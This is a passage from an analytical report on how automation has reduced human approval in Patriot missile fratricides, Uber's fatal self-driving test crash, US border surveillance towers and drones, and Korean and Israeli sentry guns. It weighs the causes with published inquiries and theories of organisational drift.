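The standby order was an attempt to restore human approval, since no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready. It failed because the command to make launchers ready could now also fire a missile. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries below him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. The missile searched for a target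 that did not exist and found the F-18. The officer had approved a launch without knowing it, and Hawley thinks he either didn't know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in.

In the earlier shooting, Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Hawley argues that they did what the Army had taught them, in a culture that stressed "trusting the system without question". Developers knew from tests that the software could misidentify aircraft, but crews were not taught this in training. The crew therefore had little reason to doubt the system, even though they had formal authority to stop the launch.

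Trust in automation was only part of the cause. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, listed two other failures first. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and Patriot batteries got too little information from other air defences. The board also described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks, but in this war Patriot faced nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 allied flights. Even if the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The fence system had the same problem with false alerts, but Patriot could fire on its false targets.

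Vaughan's theory fits the Army's part in this history best. People noticed warnings, but the system kept succeeding, so they took the warnings less seriously. The Army's human-factors programme, MANPRINT, assessed Patriot for about 20 years but concentrated on matters such as displays and controls. When tests exposed human errors, evaluators often blamed isolated training problems that someone could fix later, and Hawley reports that hardly anyone did. The theory fits the crews less well, because they could not come to accept a fault that nobody had told them about.

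Snook's theory explains less of the long-term change. By 2003 the crews were following their training, so practice had not simply drifted away from the rules. But the F-18 shooting resembles the failure he described, in which two levels of command suddenly depended on each other and understood the same order differently. The evidence for Rasmussen's theory is mixed. Several weak defences failed together, as he would expect, but the main pressure on record was the speed of missiles, not cost. His case would be stronger if the cuts in training had been made to save money.

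Hawley's two accounts also differ on whether the Army chose this change. In 2007 he wrote that the Army edged into the situation "by degrees" as it added technology. In 2017 he wrote that the Army had chosen this course after 1991, and that he had warned against it in an unpublished paper in 1992. Both may be true: the Army chose to use automatic mode, but crews gradually became less able to supervise it without anyone deciding that they should. Hawley has an interest in showing that his warning was right, but the Defense Science Board independently reached a similar view of the operators' trust in the software.

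*Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Patriot shootings as one of its four cases, instead attributes military accidents to flaws in how armed forces buy systems and develop software. This overlaps with Hawley's complaint about the waterfall, but it leads to a different remedy. Better training should help even with the old software if crews' trust is the main problem, but if procurement is, trained crews will keep struggling with a machine that gives them too few points at which to intervene. A 2006 test of new Patriot software does not settle which explanation is right, because shootings of friendly aircraft remained far too frequent but the crews' training had also fallen short of its goals.

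### Uber: one pair of eyes fewer

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It repeatedly reclassified her, discarding her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path correctly. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to delay hard braking for one second, partly to let the operator take over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to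 start braking.

The car drove itself under human supervision both before and after Uber reduced its crews. Its operating mode stayed the same, but fewer people watched it, and the other systems that might have stopped the car also changed.

| When | Who changed what | Why | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Uber switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving | The two radars could interfere, and the brakes could receive conflicting commands | Uber and Volvo both considered the systems incompatible; the NTSB found that Uber had not fully replaced the lost protection |
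| Before the crash | Uber's designers delayed hard braking by a second and ruled out emergency braking that could only soften a crash | The delay let the system drop false alarms and gave the operator time to act | The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks of the system's limits |
| September–October 2017 | Uber cut the operators in each car from two to one | A new tablet had simplified note-taking, and the cut allowed more test cars | Uber called it an operational decision; the NTSB's account of it mentions no risk assessment |
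| December 2018 | Uber restored the second operator and Volvo's braking, and added live monitoring of the driver's gaze | The crash | Internal and external reviews came first |

The second operator had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Once a tablet made that easy enough for one person, the second operator seemed redundant. But the second operator had also helped keep watch and reminded the driver to do her job. The lone operator now occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

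Cutting to one operator per car also weakened Uber's checks on attention. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* notes that Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the safety rules. Uber still had its cameras and its rule, but with no colleague in the car to see the phone, it had lost the person most likely to prompt a check. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

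Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using their phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It treated these cases as individual misconduct, although they could have been a sign that people struggle to watch a machine that seldom fails. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times with the car in control. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, so the part of the business that wanted more cars on the road was also responsible for judging the risk.

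This case supports Rasmussen more than the Patriot case does. A wish to run more cars is on record, and Uber weakened several defences for reasons that each made sense alone. One of these defences was Volvo's standard braking system, which was switched off. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below ten miles an hour in the other three. If it had been on, the operator's inattention might have gone unnoticed, as Rasmussen would expect.

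Practical drift explains why some operators used their phones despite the rule against it, but Uber punished those it caught, so the habit never became accepted practice. To support Vaughan's theory, investigators would need evidence that managers had discussed operators' inattention and come to regard it as tolerable. The 18 violations show that managers had been warned, but not how they interpreted the warning.

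The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Rasmussen's theory would reverse that emphasis, because Uber's design depended on one person's attention and its own records showed that operators' attention was unreliable. The operator's choice to stream a show was still a serious failure, and most tired or bored drivers do not do this.

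Uber's cut to a single operator also does not fit neatly into either drift or transition. Uber clearly decided to change its staffing, but apparently never decided how much supervision the cars needed. A risk assessment might still have approved the single operator, perhaps with the gaze monitor that Uber installed after the crash.

Both cases are known in detail because people died, so they are a poor guide to how often such changes lead to accidents. Some organisations under the same pressures must have kept their checks, and others must have dropped them without an accident, but federal investigators don't study either group. A fair test of the three theories would need to include both.

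### When the pressure is a good reason

Some of these pressures are legitimate, since automation has real benefits for guards and adding approvals is not a goal in itself. A robot can confront a burglar so that a guard doesn't have to, and software can sort images of deer that a guard would otherwise spend the night reviewing.

However, some of these benefits do not depend on dropping approval. The guard is equally safe in the control room whether he approves the warning or watches a countdown. His safety is therefore a good reason to use the robot but a weak reason to remove the approval step. An exception is when an enemy can jam the machine's radio link, because people could then keep the approval step only by moving closer to the machine.

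Tedium is a better reason to let software settle clear cases than to have people monitor it. Monitoring can be duller than approving and still demand constant attention. The general who asked Hawley to study the Patriot shootings described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An owner who wants to relieve the guard might help him more by reducing false alerts, or by letting the robot handle harmless actions unsupervised and giving him enough time for the rest.

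Speed and scale can justify reducing human approval. Ghanem argues for limits on autonomy in software security but acknowledges its benefits. In a 2025 US government contest that banned human help, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and 18 previously unknown flaws in real programs, at an average cost of about $152 a task. Hawley likewise supports highly automatic operation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm a crew that had to approve each shot. In Iraq, Patriot engaged all nine missiles threatening the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

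Restoring approval can also weaken a defence against fast attacks. After the F-18 shooting, Patriot crews could fire only with specific permission from the Air Force, and a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for it. Hawley writes that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more allied aircraft were shot down, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop, so there was no test of whether the rule would have kept crews from firing in time.

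## How did US border surveillance move from watching screens to answering alerts?

The Border Patrol guards the land between official crossings for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and for years it added cameras faster than staff to watch them. CBP has responded by using software to monitor the footage. Operators who used to search screens for people now increasingly wait for a tower to send an alert that it has detected someone, then decide how to respond.

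### Watching screens

The older system uses remote video towers, which carry cameras and a spotlight. Someone in a control room watches the video, turns and zooms the cameras, and calls agents in the field. Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier* describes the operations room in Tucson, Arizona, where agents also had live feeds from hundreds of motion sensors and from cameras hidden in trees and in the drains under the border town of Nogales.

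Operators watch many pictures over long shifts in which little happens, and people miss things under those conditions. Texas tried to share the work in 2006, when its governor spent $5 million to stream border cameras to a public website and invite citizens to keep watch. Visits fell steadily over the next three years, according to Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026), because miles of empty border are dull to watch. Paid operators look at the same kind of picture but, unlike the volunteers, can't leave when they are bored.

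CBP wanted to automate part of this job long before software could recognise a person. Dave Maass, director of investigations at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says in The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* that for over 20 years ground sensors were supposed to make nearby cameras turn towards them, but the technology "never seemed to work". Reason's *Homeland Security is spending $1 billion on 'autonomous' border surveillance towers* (2026) describes a series of such programmes, starting in 1997 and ending with SBInet, a "virtual fence" of linked sensors that the government cancelled in 2011.

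With Anduril's autonomous surveillance towers, the handover from sensor to camera finally worked. In July 2020 CBP moved the towers from research into its regular budget. It had 60 of them at the time, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Makes Autonomous Surveillance Tower a Program of Record*.

### One detection, step by step

The table compares what would happen with each kind of tower if four people walked up a dry riverbed at night, within its range. The steps for the autonomous tower follow the descriptions in Rahman (2026), in *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border*, and in Big Bend Sentinel's *Border Patrol installs new surveillance towers in Big Bend region* (2021).

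| Step | Remote video tower | Autonomous tower |
|---|---|---|
| Notice movement | An operator scans the screens | Radar picks up the movement |
| Look closer | The operator turns and zooms the camera | The tower turns its camera towards the movement |
| Classify | The operator judges the picture | Software labels the shapes as people, vehicles or animals |
| Follow | The operator keeps the camera on the group | Software tracks the group |
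| Raise the alarm | The operator calls colleagues | Software alerts an agent |
| Confirm | The operator has already done this | The agent decides what the tower has found |
| Dispatch | A person decides whether to send agents | A person decides whether to send agents |
| Stop and arrest | Agents on the ground decide | Agents on the ground decide |

A human remains in the loop for dispatch and arrest. People still make every decision that brings an agent face to face with the group, and no agent goes out unless someone answers the alert.

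The tower can leave an arrest entirely to people, but the earlier steps no longer need them. Its software controls where the camera points and selects which shapes to report. An agent who happened to be watching might notice a mistake, but the tower's main selling point is that nobody has to watch. If the software labels the four people as cattle, the agent may never hear of them. This resembles level 9 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which a person learns only what the program selects.

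Newer hardware may make this division harder to reverse. General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), a rival of Anduril, has designed a tower that recognises images on site, so it does not have to send full-quality video to human monitors. According to Washington Technology, this lets the tower use a satellite link, which carries less data. This is useful in remote areas, but an operator who receives only alerts and reduced video is less likely to spot what the software missed.

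The labels can also go beyond what a camera sees. Mike Wagner, GDIT's vice president for border security, told the news site Defense One that the models behind the tower had learned to tell a cow from a person and to pick out "a person with a backpack that's full of potential contraband", according to Washington Technology. A camera can't see inside a closed backpack, so an agent who reads such a label before looking at the picture gets a suspicion along with the detection, which invites automation bias.

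### "Only" periodic monitoring

CBP presented its automation plans to contractors at an annual briefing in January 2024. If the plans worked, officials wrote, "operators would need only to periodically monitor the system for accountability and compliance". The Markup, which first reported the plans, counted 12 components in the engineering centre that handles the agency's command, control and communications. One was autonomous at the time, and nine would be once CBP reached its goal.

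CBP said it moved to alerts mainly because it was missing too many crossings when agents spent long shifts in front of computers, and because it lacked the staff to watch ever more equipment. According to a 2022 document shared at the briefing, any new technology without AI would need more people to monitor it around the clock, while autonomous systems should need fewer.

The research on vigilance supports the first reason, but it doesn't show that occasional monitoring is enough. An operator who checks once an hour cannot correct a label the software got wrong forty minutes earlier. Checking for "accountability and compliance" sounds more like an audit than supervision, and it would leave people out of the loop for the surveillance steps most of the time. The Markup goes further and describes the goal as largely eliminating the human element between a crossing and an interception. CBP's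 own slide was less sweeping. It showed a sensor alerting a tower, which then identified and tracked the target before handing it over to people.

Practice has moved more slowly than the plan in the briefing. Two years later, *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that specialists on the Canadian border still monitor video feeds from camera towers and that CBP has trouble staffing these posts.

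CBP stated its aim and reasons in public documents, so the change looks more like a deliberate transition than drift. But CBP wrote them for contractors, and The Markup notes that such material often goes unnoticed.

### A law that defines "autonomous"

Congress then turned CBP's preference into a condition for funding. Section 90004 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, gives CBP $6.168 billion for border technology and screening through September 2029. CBP may not spend any of this money on surveillance towers along the southwest or northern border unless it has tested and accepted them as autonomous.

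AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025) defines an autonomous system as one that uses AI or other algorithms to detect, identify, classify and track "items of interest" accurately and in real time. The system must also be able to make "operational adjustments" without active involvement by staff or "continuous human command or control".

This condition covers what a tower can do, not how CBP uses it. CBP could buy an autonomous tower and still pay somebody to watch its camera, although it would be paying twice for the same work. "Operational adjustments" would include turning a camera, but the definition does not mention sending agents or arresting anyone. It also requires accuracy without saying how much, and CBP, which wants the towers, decides whether they meet the definition.

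The law requires CBP to buy only autonomous towers with the money in this section of the law, but CBP could still buy other kinds from its ordinary budget. That budget is small by comparison, so the exception may matter little. Some accounts make the restriction sound broader, such as *Trump's $46 billion 'smart wall' with Mexico bets on AI and scale* (Santana, 2026), which says the law requires CBP to buy only autonomous towers.

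At first only Anduril qualified, a CBP spokesperson confirmed to The Intercept in July 2025. The Intercept's article *Trump's Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* observes that the legal definition reads like a description of Anduril's product. In December 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, awarded the company more than $360 million for its towers.

Rivals caught up within a year. CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, told lawmakers in April 2026 that four vendors had passed "the autonomy test" and that a second round would follow in a month or two, according to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border*. He said agents and outside validators take part in the testing. IC News' *GDIT's autonomous surveillance towers attain CBP certification* reported that GDIT, which had supplied 200 of the existing towers in Texas, announced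 its certification on 22 April.

The law therefore gave every supplier a reason to build towers that work without a person watching, because only those towers could compete for the new funding. This incentive may influence the market for longer than Anduril's head start, which the law did not turn into a lasting monopoly.

### How many towers, and for how much?

GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) gives two figures for the number of towers now in the field, 803 and 830. The lower figure fits the plan described in the report, which is to add 1,497 towers for a total of 2,300 by March 2034. According to The Markup, the target for 2034 was only 1,000 in early 2024. The current total includes older camera towers as well as autonomous ones, so it does not show how many operate without a person watching the screen. CBP is also converting old towers and planned to add AI to 148 of them in 2026.

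CBP expects about $1 billion from the 2025 Act for new towers and upgrades. For the 2027 fiscal year, the White House has requested another $96.6 million to support a network of 890 towers, 95 of them new. Together, these sums may not cover the full plan. In 2024, DHS approved the purchase of up to 42 autonomous towers for $34 million, or about $810,000 each. At that price, 1,497 towers would cost $1.2 billion, excluding upgrades to old towers. GAO adds that the programme needs more money than planned to keep its towers running.

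The programme has also operated since 2022 without an approved baseline, the document that sets its goals for cost, schedule and performance. DHS policy did not yet require one, and CBP officials blamed the delay partly on unstable funding and orders to buy particular towers. But auditors have little to measure the expansion against without approved goals. In October 2025 DHS dissolved the office that oversaw its largest purchases, though it had restored at least part of the office by May 2026.

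### Agents in the field

Officials defend the towers mainly as a way to use agents better. Scott calls agents CBP's most valuable resource, and supporters argue that agents who do not have to watch screens can patrol instead. GDIT makes the same case for its product.

The second argument for this surveillance is that it helps agents rescue migrants. Colleen Putzel-Kavanaugh, an analyst at the Migration Policy Institute, told The Markup that remote towers and mobile phones have helped the Border Patrol find migrants who were hurt, ill or dehydrated. Border authorities told Context that smugglers are to blame for migrants' deaths and that agents need advanced surveillance to find and save people. An automated tower could plausibly detect someone whom a tired operator would miss.

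Both arguments depend on someone being free to answer the alert. Software can reduce the work of watching screens, but each extra detection is another alert to answer, and DHS staffing has lagged behind its sensors for years. CBP could respond to more alerts by moving people from the control room to the field, but only if it kept their positions once they were no longer needed to watch screens.

Crossings have also fallen. The Border Patrol recorded nearly 250,000 encounters on the Mexican border in December 2023, or about 8,000 a day. In all of fiscal 2026 it made 98,708 apprehensions there, or about 270 a day. Watching a screen is even duller with so few crossings, which strengthens the case for software. But if the false alarm rate stays the same, a larger share of alerts will be false, for the same reason as with the depot's cameras.

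### What do the published figures show?

GAO reports that existing towers have met the programme's three main performance requirements, for detection, availability and data transmission, but that CBP has not begun testing future deployments against them. GAO's assessment gives no detection or false alarm rate, so an outsider cannot tell how many people a tower misses or how many of its alerts are triggered by animals such as cows.

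Passing the autonomy test shows that CBP was satisfied, but not how accurate the tower is. Neither FedScoop's account of Scott's testimony nor GDIT's announcement includes accuracy figures.

Maass told Reason that no study has shown that the towers improve awareness of what is happening at the border or deter illegal crossings. He also said that the inspector general, GAO or Congress examines each new programme after a few years and finds it wasteful and ineffective. Earlier failures are a reason for caution, but much of that record predates software that can recognise people, so it provides little evidence of how accurate the current towers are.

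DHS also publishes an inventory of its AI systems. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 35 law enforcement uses that the department labelled "high impact" in 2025, meaning their output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. According to FedScoop, systems with this label need testing before deployment and an assessment of their impact.

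A Just Security analysis of an inventory found that DHS appears to treat many tools as having no such impact if a person reviews the output. Its example is a CBP system that tells people, animals and vehicles apart at the border. If that reading is correct, the software faces fewer checks because an agent answers its alerts. The agent's review would be a weak safeguard, since an agent can reject a false alert but cannot review a person the software never reported.

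### Deaths within range

The most extensive outside evidence concerns people who died near the towers. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), an MIT Technology Review investigation, begins with José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico in April 2024 within range of three newly installed towers. Landfill workers noticed him before the Border Patrol did. His body lay 360 feet from the nearest tower, and an autopsy concluded that he died of exposure.

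Reporters at *MIT Technology Review* compared nearly 4,000 places where human remains had turned up with the positions of nearly 600 surveillance towers. *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026), a news summary of their work, reports that more than 1,050 people died within the advertised range of a tower between 2015 and early 2026. More than 110 of them died near towers that Anduril had built since 2021.

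Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that a death near a tower does not mean the tower missed anyone. The second point is fair. CBP puts towers where many people cross, so some deaths would occur near them even if they worked well. Hills can also hide a person from a camera, but *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) reports a separate analysis of at least 138 cases in California, which found that more than half of the remains lay where a camera should have had a clear view. A fairer test would also count the people whom agents rescued after a tower alert.

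Current and former agents and officials described failures at several steps. Some towers did not capture crossings at all, and some software classified groups of people as cattle. In other cases the alert arrived, but agents were too stretched to respond. Better software would reduce the classification errors, but it would not help agents respond to more alerts and might even increase the number they receive.

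The number of deaths cannot show which failure was most common. CBP's records might. But people who spoke to the reporters said the agency has never audited deaths near its towers, according to *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026). CBP says it evaluates the towers on detection, response, agents' safety and results. An audit could establish, for each death, whether the radar detected the person, how the software labeled them, and whether an agent opened the alert.

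Outsiders have few ways to do this. The artist Dylan Anthony Gonzales stood near autonomous towers and filed requests for everything the towers had recorded of him, giving the exact location and a three-hour period. In *What AI surveillance sees in the Borderlands*, Rosenthal (2026) presents the work as a study of the limits of transparency.

### The routes people take instead

Critics also argue that towers endanger people who avoid them. In These Times' *Biden's Invisible Border Wall* reports that Samuel Chambers, a geographer at the University of Arizona, found a significant correlation in southern Arizona between the locations of surveillance equipment, the routes migrants take and the places where human remains are found. This doesn't show that the equipment causes deaths, since CBP may place it along routes that were already dangerous. But a 2025 study in *Political Geography* suggests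 one way it could, finding that people who went around surveillance zones lost twice as much water on the way.

A 2020 study by the research organisation RAND found that towers in some places also made it harder for Border Patrol agents to catch people, because crossers took detours to avoid the towers. Washington Technology, which describes both studies, cautions that neither tested AI towers, which might cover so much ground that no detour remains. Putzel-Kavanaugh also thought it too early to say whether full automation would push people onto more dangerous routes. She suggested that some might instead walk up to a tower and ask the Border Patrol to pick them up.

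The deaths within range and the dangerous detours need different remedies. More accurate software and faster responses should help people a tower can see, but not those who stay out of its sight. If towers became known for catching more people, more might take detours to avoid them. A count of bodies near towers would miss deaths on those detours.

### Drones that answer the alert

At present, a person decides whether to send someone to an alert, but CBP is considering drones that would respond first. Procurement records from November 2026, which Rahman describes, outline drones that would launch automatically from docking stations when a tower or sensor raised an alert. They would take off within five minutes, with a goal of three, then track several targets and send live video to agents before flying back to recharge. CBP is still researching what companies can offer, and the records show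 no decision to buy.

Such drones, rather than agents, would make the first physical response. People would be on the loop for a launch without approval if an agent could see it coming and recall the drone in time, and out of the loop if nobody was watching. Arrests would still need an agent. A good argument for the drones is that they could show an alert was only cattle before anyone drove an hour to check, and could find an injured person sooner. But a mistaken label would now send an aircraft after someone, where before an agent only had to glance at a picture.

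A different design leaves more of the decision to people. *Advanced UAS Border Monitoring* (Larson, Mann and Waddle, 2026), a proposal from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, would have agents draw the patrol routes in advance. The drones would then launch, fly the routes and return on their own, and software would notify staff of anything unusual. The proposal says notifications would be instant, but in the patrol it describes, the drone uploads its latest data after it returns to the dock. By then, the people it filmed could have moved on. The proposal also says the Border Patrol has already used such drones to cut response times from hours to minutes, but gives no measurements.

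CBP has also tested four-legged robots. The Federation of American Scientists' *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection* proposes that ground robots and drones be allowed to deliver water or connect a person in distress to an agent, but never to use force, threaten or detain anyone. These limits would apply whether an agent steered the machine or it moved by itself.

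## Have armed border guns moved from human firing to automatic firing?

On the US border, agents still make every decision to confront someone. South Korea and Israel have connected similar sensors to machine guns, so a mistake there could kill someone. Their sentry guns use ordinary and heat-sensing cameras to find people and can keep the barrel pointed at a target. Software now does much of the watching, but there is no public evidence that either country lets it decide to shoot someone at a border.

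The most useful survey of these weapons, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), found only three models. It suggests calling them "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" because armies used the autonomy mainly to keep a constant watch.

| Gun and maker | Completed | Could it fire automatically? | Who fired in practice? |
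|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1, Samsung (South Korea) | 2006 | Disputed | A soldier, according to accounts of its trials; out of service by 2017 |
| Sentry Tech, Rafael (Israel) | 2007 | No evidence of it, though planners discussed it | A soldier in a command centre |
| Super aEgis II, DODAAM (South Korea) | 2010 | Yes | A person, at every customer's site, according to the maker |

An engineer or a test can establish whether a gun can fire automatically, but only the gun's settings or a record of its shots can show whether an army uses it that way. Armies rarely publish either, so a lack of reports of automatic firing does not prove that it never happened.

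### SGR-A1: a disputed firing mode

Samsung developed the SGR-A1 to replace human sentries on the border with North Korea. It could spot a person up to two miles away by day and one mile by night, issue a spoken warning and recognise raised hands as surrender. Its machine gun had a range of 800 metres.

The main source for an automatic firing mode is *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) wrote in it that either a soldier or the robot could fire the gun, the robot in a "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". They gave no source for this and described no occasion when the mode was used.

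Samsung denied that its robots had an automatic firing mode. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) quotes a company spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, who said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". In 2007, the company had told Popular Science that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button.

Velez-Green nevertheless leans towards believing that the automatic mode existed. He cites the head of Samsung's development team, who said in 2007 that a human "should" make the final decision to shoot, and infers that the robot could make that decision itself. But the team's head could also have been explaining why the team had left that ability out. Velez-Green adds that several news outlets reported the mode, but their reports are separate evidence only if they did not rely on the same few sources. His better point is that Samsung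 and the government had a motive to deny the mode, since the gun had already brought South Korea bad press. He concedes that outsiders cannot be sure.

The two accounts may also describe different versions of the gun. Lin and colleagues could have been describing a prototype or a planned function, while Samsung was describing the model the army tested in 2010. A gun that already finds and follows its target needs little more to fire automatically, so a maker could add or lock that function with little change visible to an outsider.

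Accounts of how the army used the gun are more consistent. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) reported that South Korea had placed armed robots at a guard post on the southern side of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip between the two Koreas. According to Engadget, the robots used heat and motion sensors and alerted a command centre, where people controlled the guns. Boulanin and Verbruggen add that each gun reportedly needed at least two people, an operator and a commander.

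They also write that South Korea never deployed the guns inside the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there, but did try the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq. This may be consistent with the report of the 2010 trial, since "the southern side" could mean just outside the zone. The army had planned to put the robots at guard posts along the whole 250-kilometre border if the trial succeeded. The SGR-A1 was out of service by 2017, so any expansion had ended by then.

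### Super aEgis II: automatic first, approval later

DODAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II to detect people, question and warn them through a speech system, and then fire, all without human help. Prospective customers feared that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company offered three operating modes, with a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, an operator must unlock the gun with a password and then give the command to shoot.

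According to DODAAM, every customer chose to keep a human in the loop. The gun therefore moved from automatic firing to human approval because its buyers wanted less autonomy than the supplier had offered. The buyers included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which used the gun to guard air bases and other important sites. Many of the people near an air base's fence work there, which may be why the buyers worried about mistakes.

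Boulanin and Verbruggen take this account largely from a 2015 BBC article. The claim about customers' settings rests on the word of DODAAM, which had an interest in reassuring the public that people controlled its gun. The automatic modes also remained available, so a customer could have switched to one later without buying new equipment or telling anyone.

The customers' reason for wanting human approval may not last either. DODAAM was reportedly working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform. As the gun improves, buyers who require approval only because it makes mistakes have less reason to do so, though buyers who think a person should make any decision to kill would still require it.

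### Sentry Tech: a button in a command centre

Israel began installing Sentry Tech, which the army called Roeh-Yoreh ("See-Shoot"), along the Gaza fence in 2007. *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border* (Opall-Rome, 2007) described "automated kill zones" along the 60-kilometre border, but people still decided whether to fire. Sensors found a possible target and the gun turned towards it. Once someone had verified the target and authorised its destruction, an operator in a command centre pressed a button to shoot.

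The guns let Israel send fewer patrols where they might face ambushes or snipers, while infantry stayed in reserve. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying "See-Shoot" RWS Along Gaza* noted that a human still had to activate and fire the gun, "for now". Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* later confirmed that the system was operational and that observers activated it from a command centre.

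A 2007 Wired article, reposted on Norman Finkelstein's website, reported that the eventual aim was a "closed-loop" system that needed no human intervention. People would continue to approve each shot until commanders fully trusted the network of sensors. As with the Super aEgis II, the reason for human approval was doubt about the machine's accuracy.

There is no sign that Israel carried out this plan. Ynetnews' *Step-by-step*, an account of the attack on 7 October 2023, still describes the system as remotely controlled by observers. Bernstein and Jeffery's *Israeli firm unveils armed robot to patrol volatile borders* describes the new robot as remote-controlled too.

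Requiring a person to fire the guns did not guarantee enough attention for each one. One command centre could control up to 15 guns, so an attack on several stretches of fence at once could leave some without an available operator.

### How the Gaza fence failed

At the start of its assault on 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked the fence's equipment. The American military newspaper Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that Hamas used drones carrying explosives, which cost as little as $6,500 online, to knock out cameras, communications and remote-controlled guns along the $1 billion barrier. Footage of the attack shows a drone targeting the See-Shoot system, according to Ynetnews.

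The Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, describes the attack in more detail, partly from Hamas's footage. Drones dropped explosives into the generators of communications towers and onto some of the gun turrets. Snipers shot at cameras and at the guns' exposed ammunition boxes, while jamming stopped an army headquarters from sending an alert. According to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, the Israeli army later counted 57 drones, 3,889 rockets and about 5,500 attackers, who came through 114 breaches in the fence as well as by sea and air.

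A remote gun fails if anything it depends on fails. Suppose it needs a working camera, an undamaged turret, a communications link and a staffed control room, and an attacker has a one-in-three chance of disabling each, independently of the others. The gun then has only about a 20% chance of still working after an attack (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). In practice the odds may be worse, since one hit on a tower can disable several guns.

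Automatic firing would remove some of these weak points, but a gun that needed only its camera and turret would still survive only about 44% of the time in the same example. In more than half of the cases where it survived, the link or the control room would be gone, so nobody could stop the gun remotely. An army that had intended to keep people on the loop would then have guns firing without human supervision, possibly while residents and its own soldiers were fleeing past them.

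### What the inquiries blamed

Within days, four senior Israeli security officials told The New York Times that the main failure was relying too much on a remote-controlled fence and protecting it poorly, according to The Times of Israel's *Troops recount rockets forced them to hide, blinding the IDF*. They also said border guards had not acted on an urgent warning.

The army's own inquiry, partly published in February 2025, gave a broader explanation. Center for Israel Education (2025) lists its findings as including overreliance on technological surveillance, missed warnings, poor preparation and a mistaken view of what Hamas intended and could do. Israel365 News, summarising the same inquiry, emphasises the army's assumption that it would have early warning and how badly the attackers outnumbered its troops. A later review led by retired general Sami Turgeman examined the army's investigations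 and named six main causes. Israel Today (2025) reports that failures of intelligence, of the army's basic assumptions about Gaza and of operations came first.

The army probably relied on technology partly because of those assumptions. An army that does not expect an invasion has little reason to keep many soldiers behind a fence full of sensors, or to protect the sensors well. Israel National News reported that the army's inquiry found that an operations room for the border cameras stood where Hamas could see it, and that only three of the area's five surveillance balloons were working. Another part of the inquiry found that commanders had considered an attack from the air unlikely, the outlet reported. On the night before the attack, the chief of staff was more concerned about tunnels, which Hamas did not use.

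Critics also use the phrase "reliance on technology" to refer to intelligence gathering. DW quotes an Israeli military correspondent who wrote that the country's leaders had become "addicted" to intelligence from sophisticated technology. More soldiers at the fence could have made up for a broken camera. They would have done less to correct the mistaken belief that Hamas did not want a war, but they would have reduced the harm it caused.

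### Soldiers return to the fence

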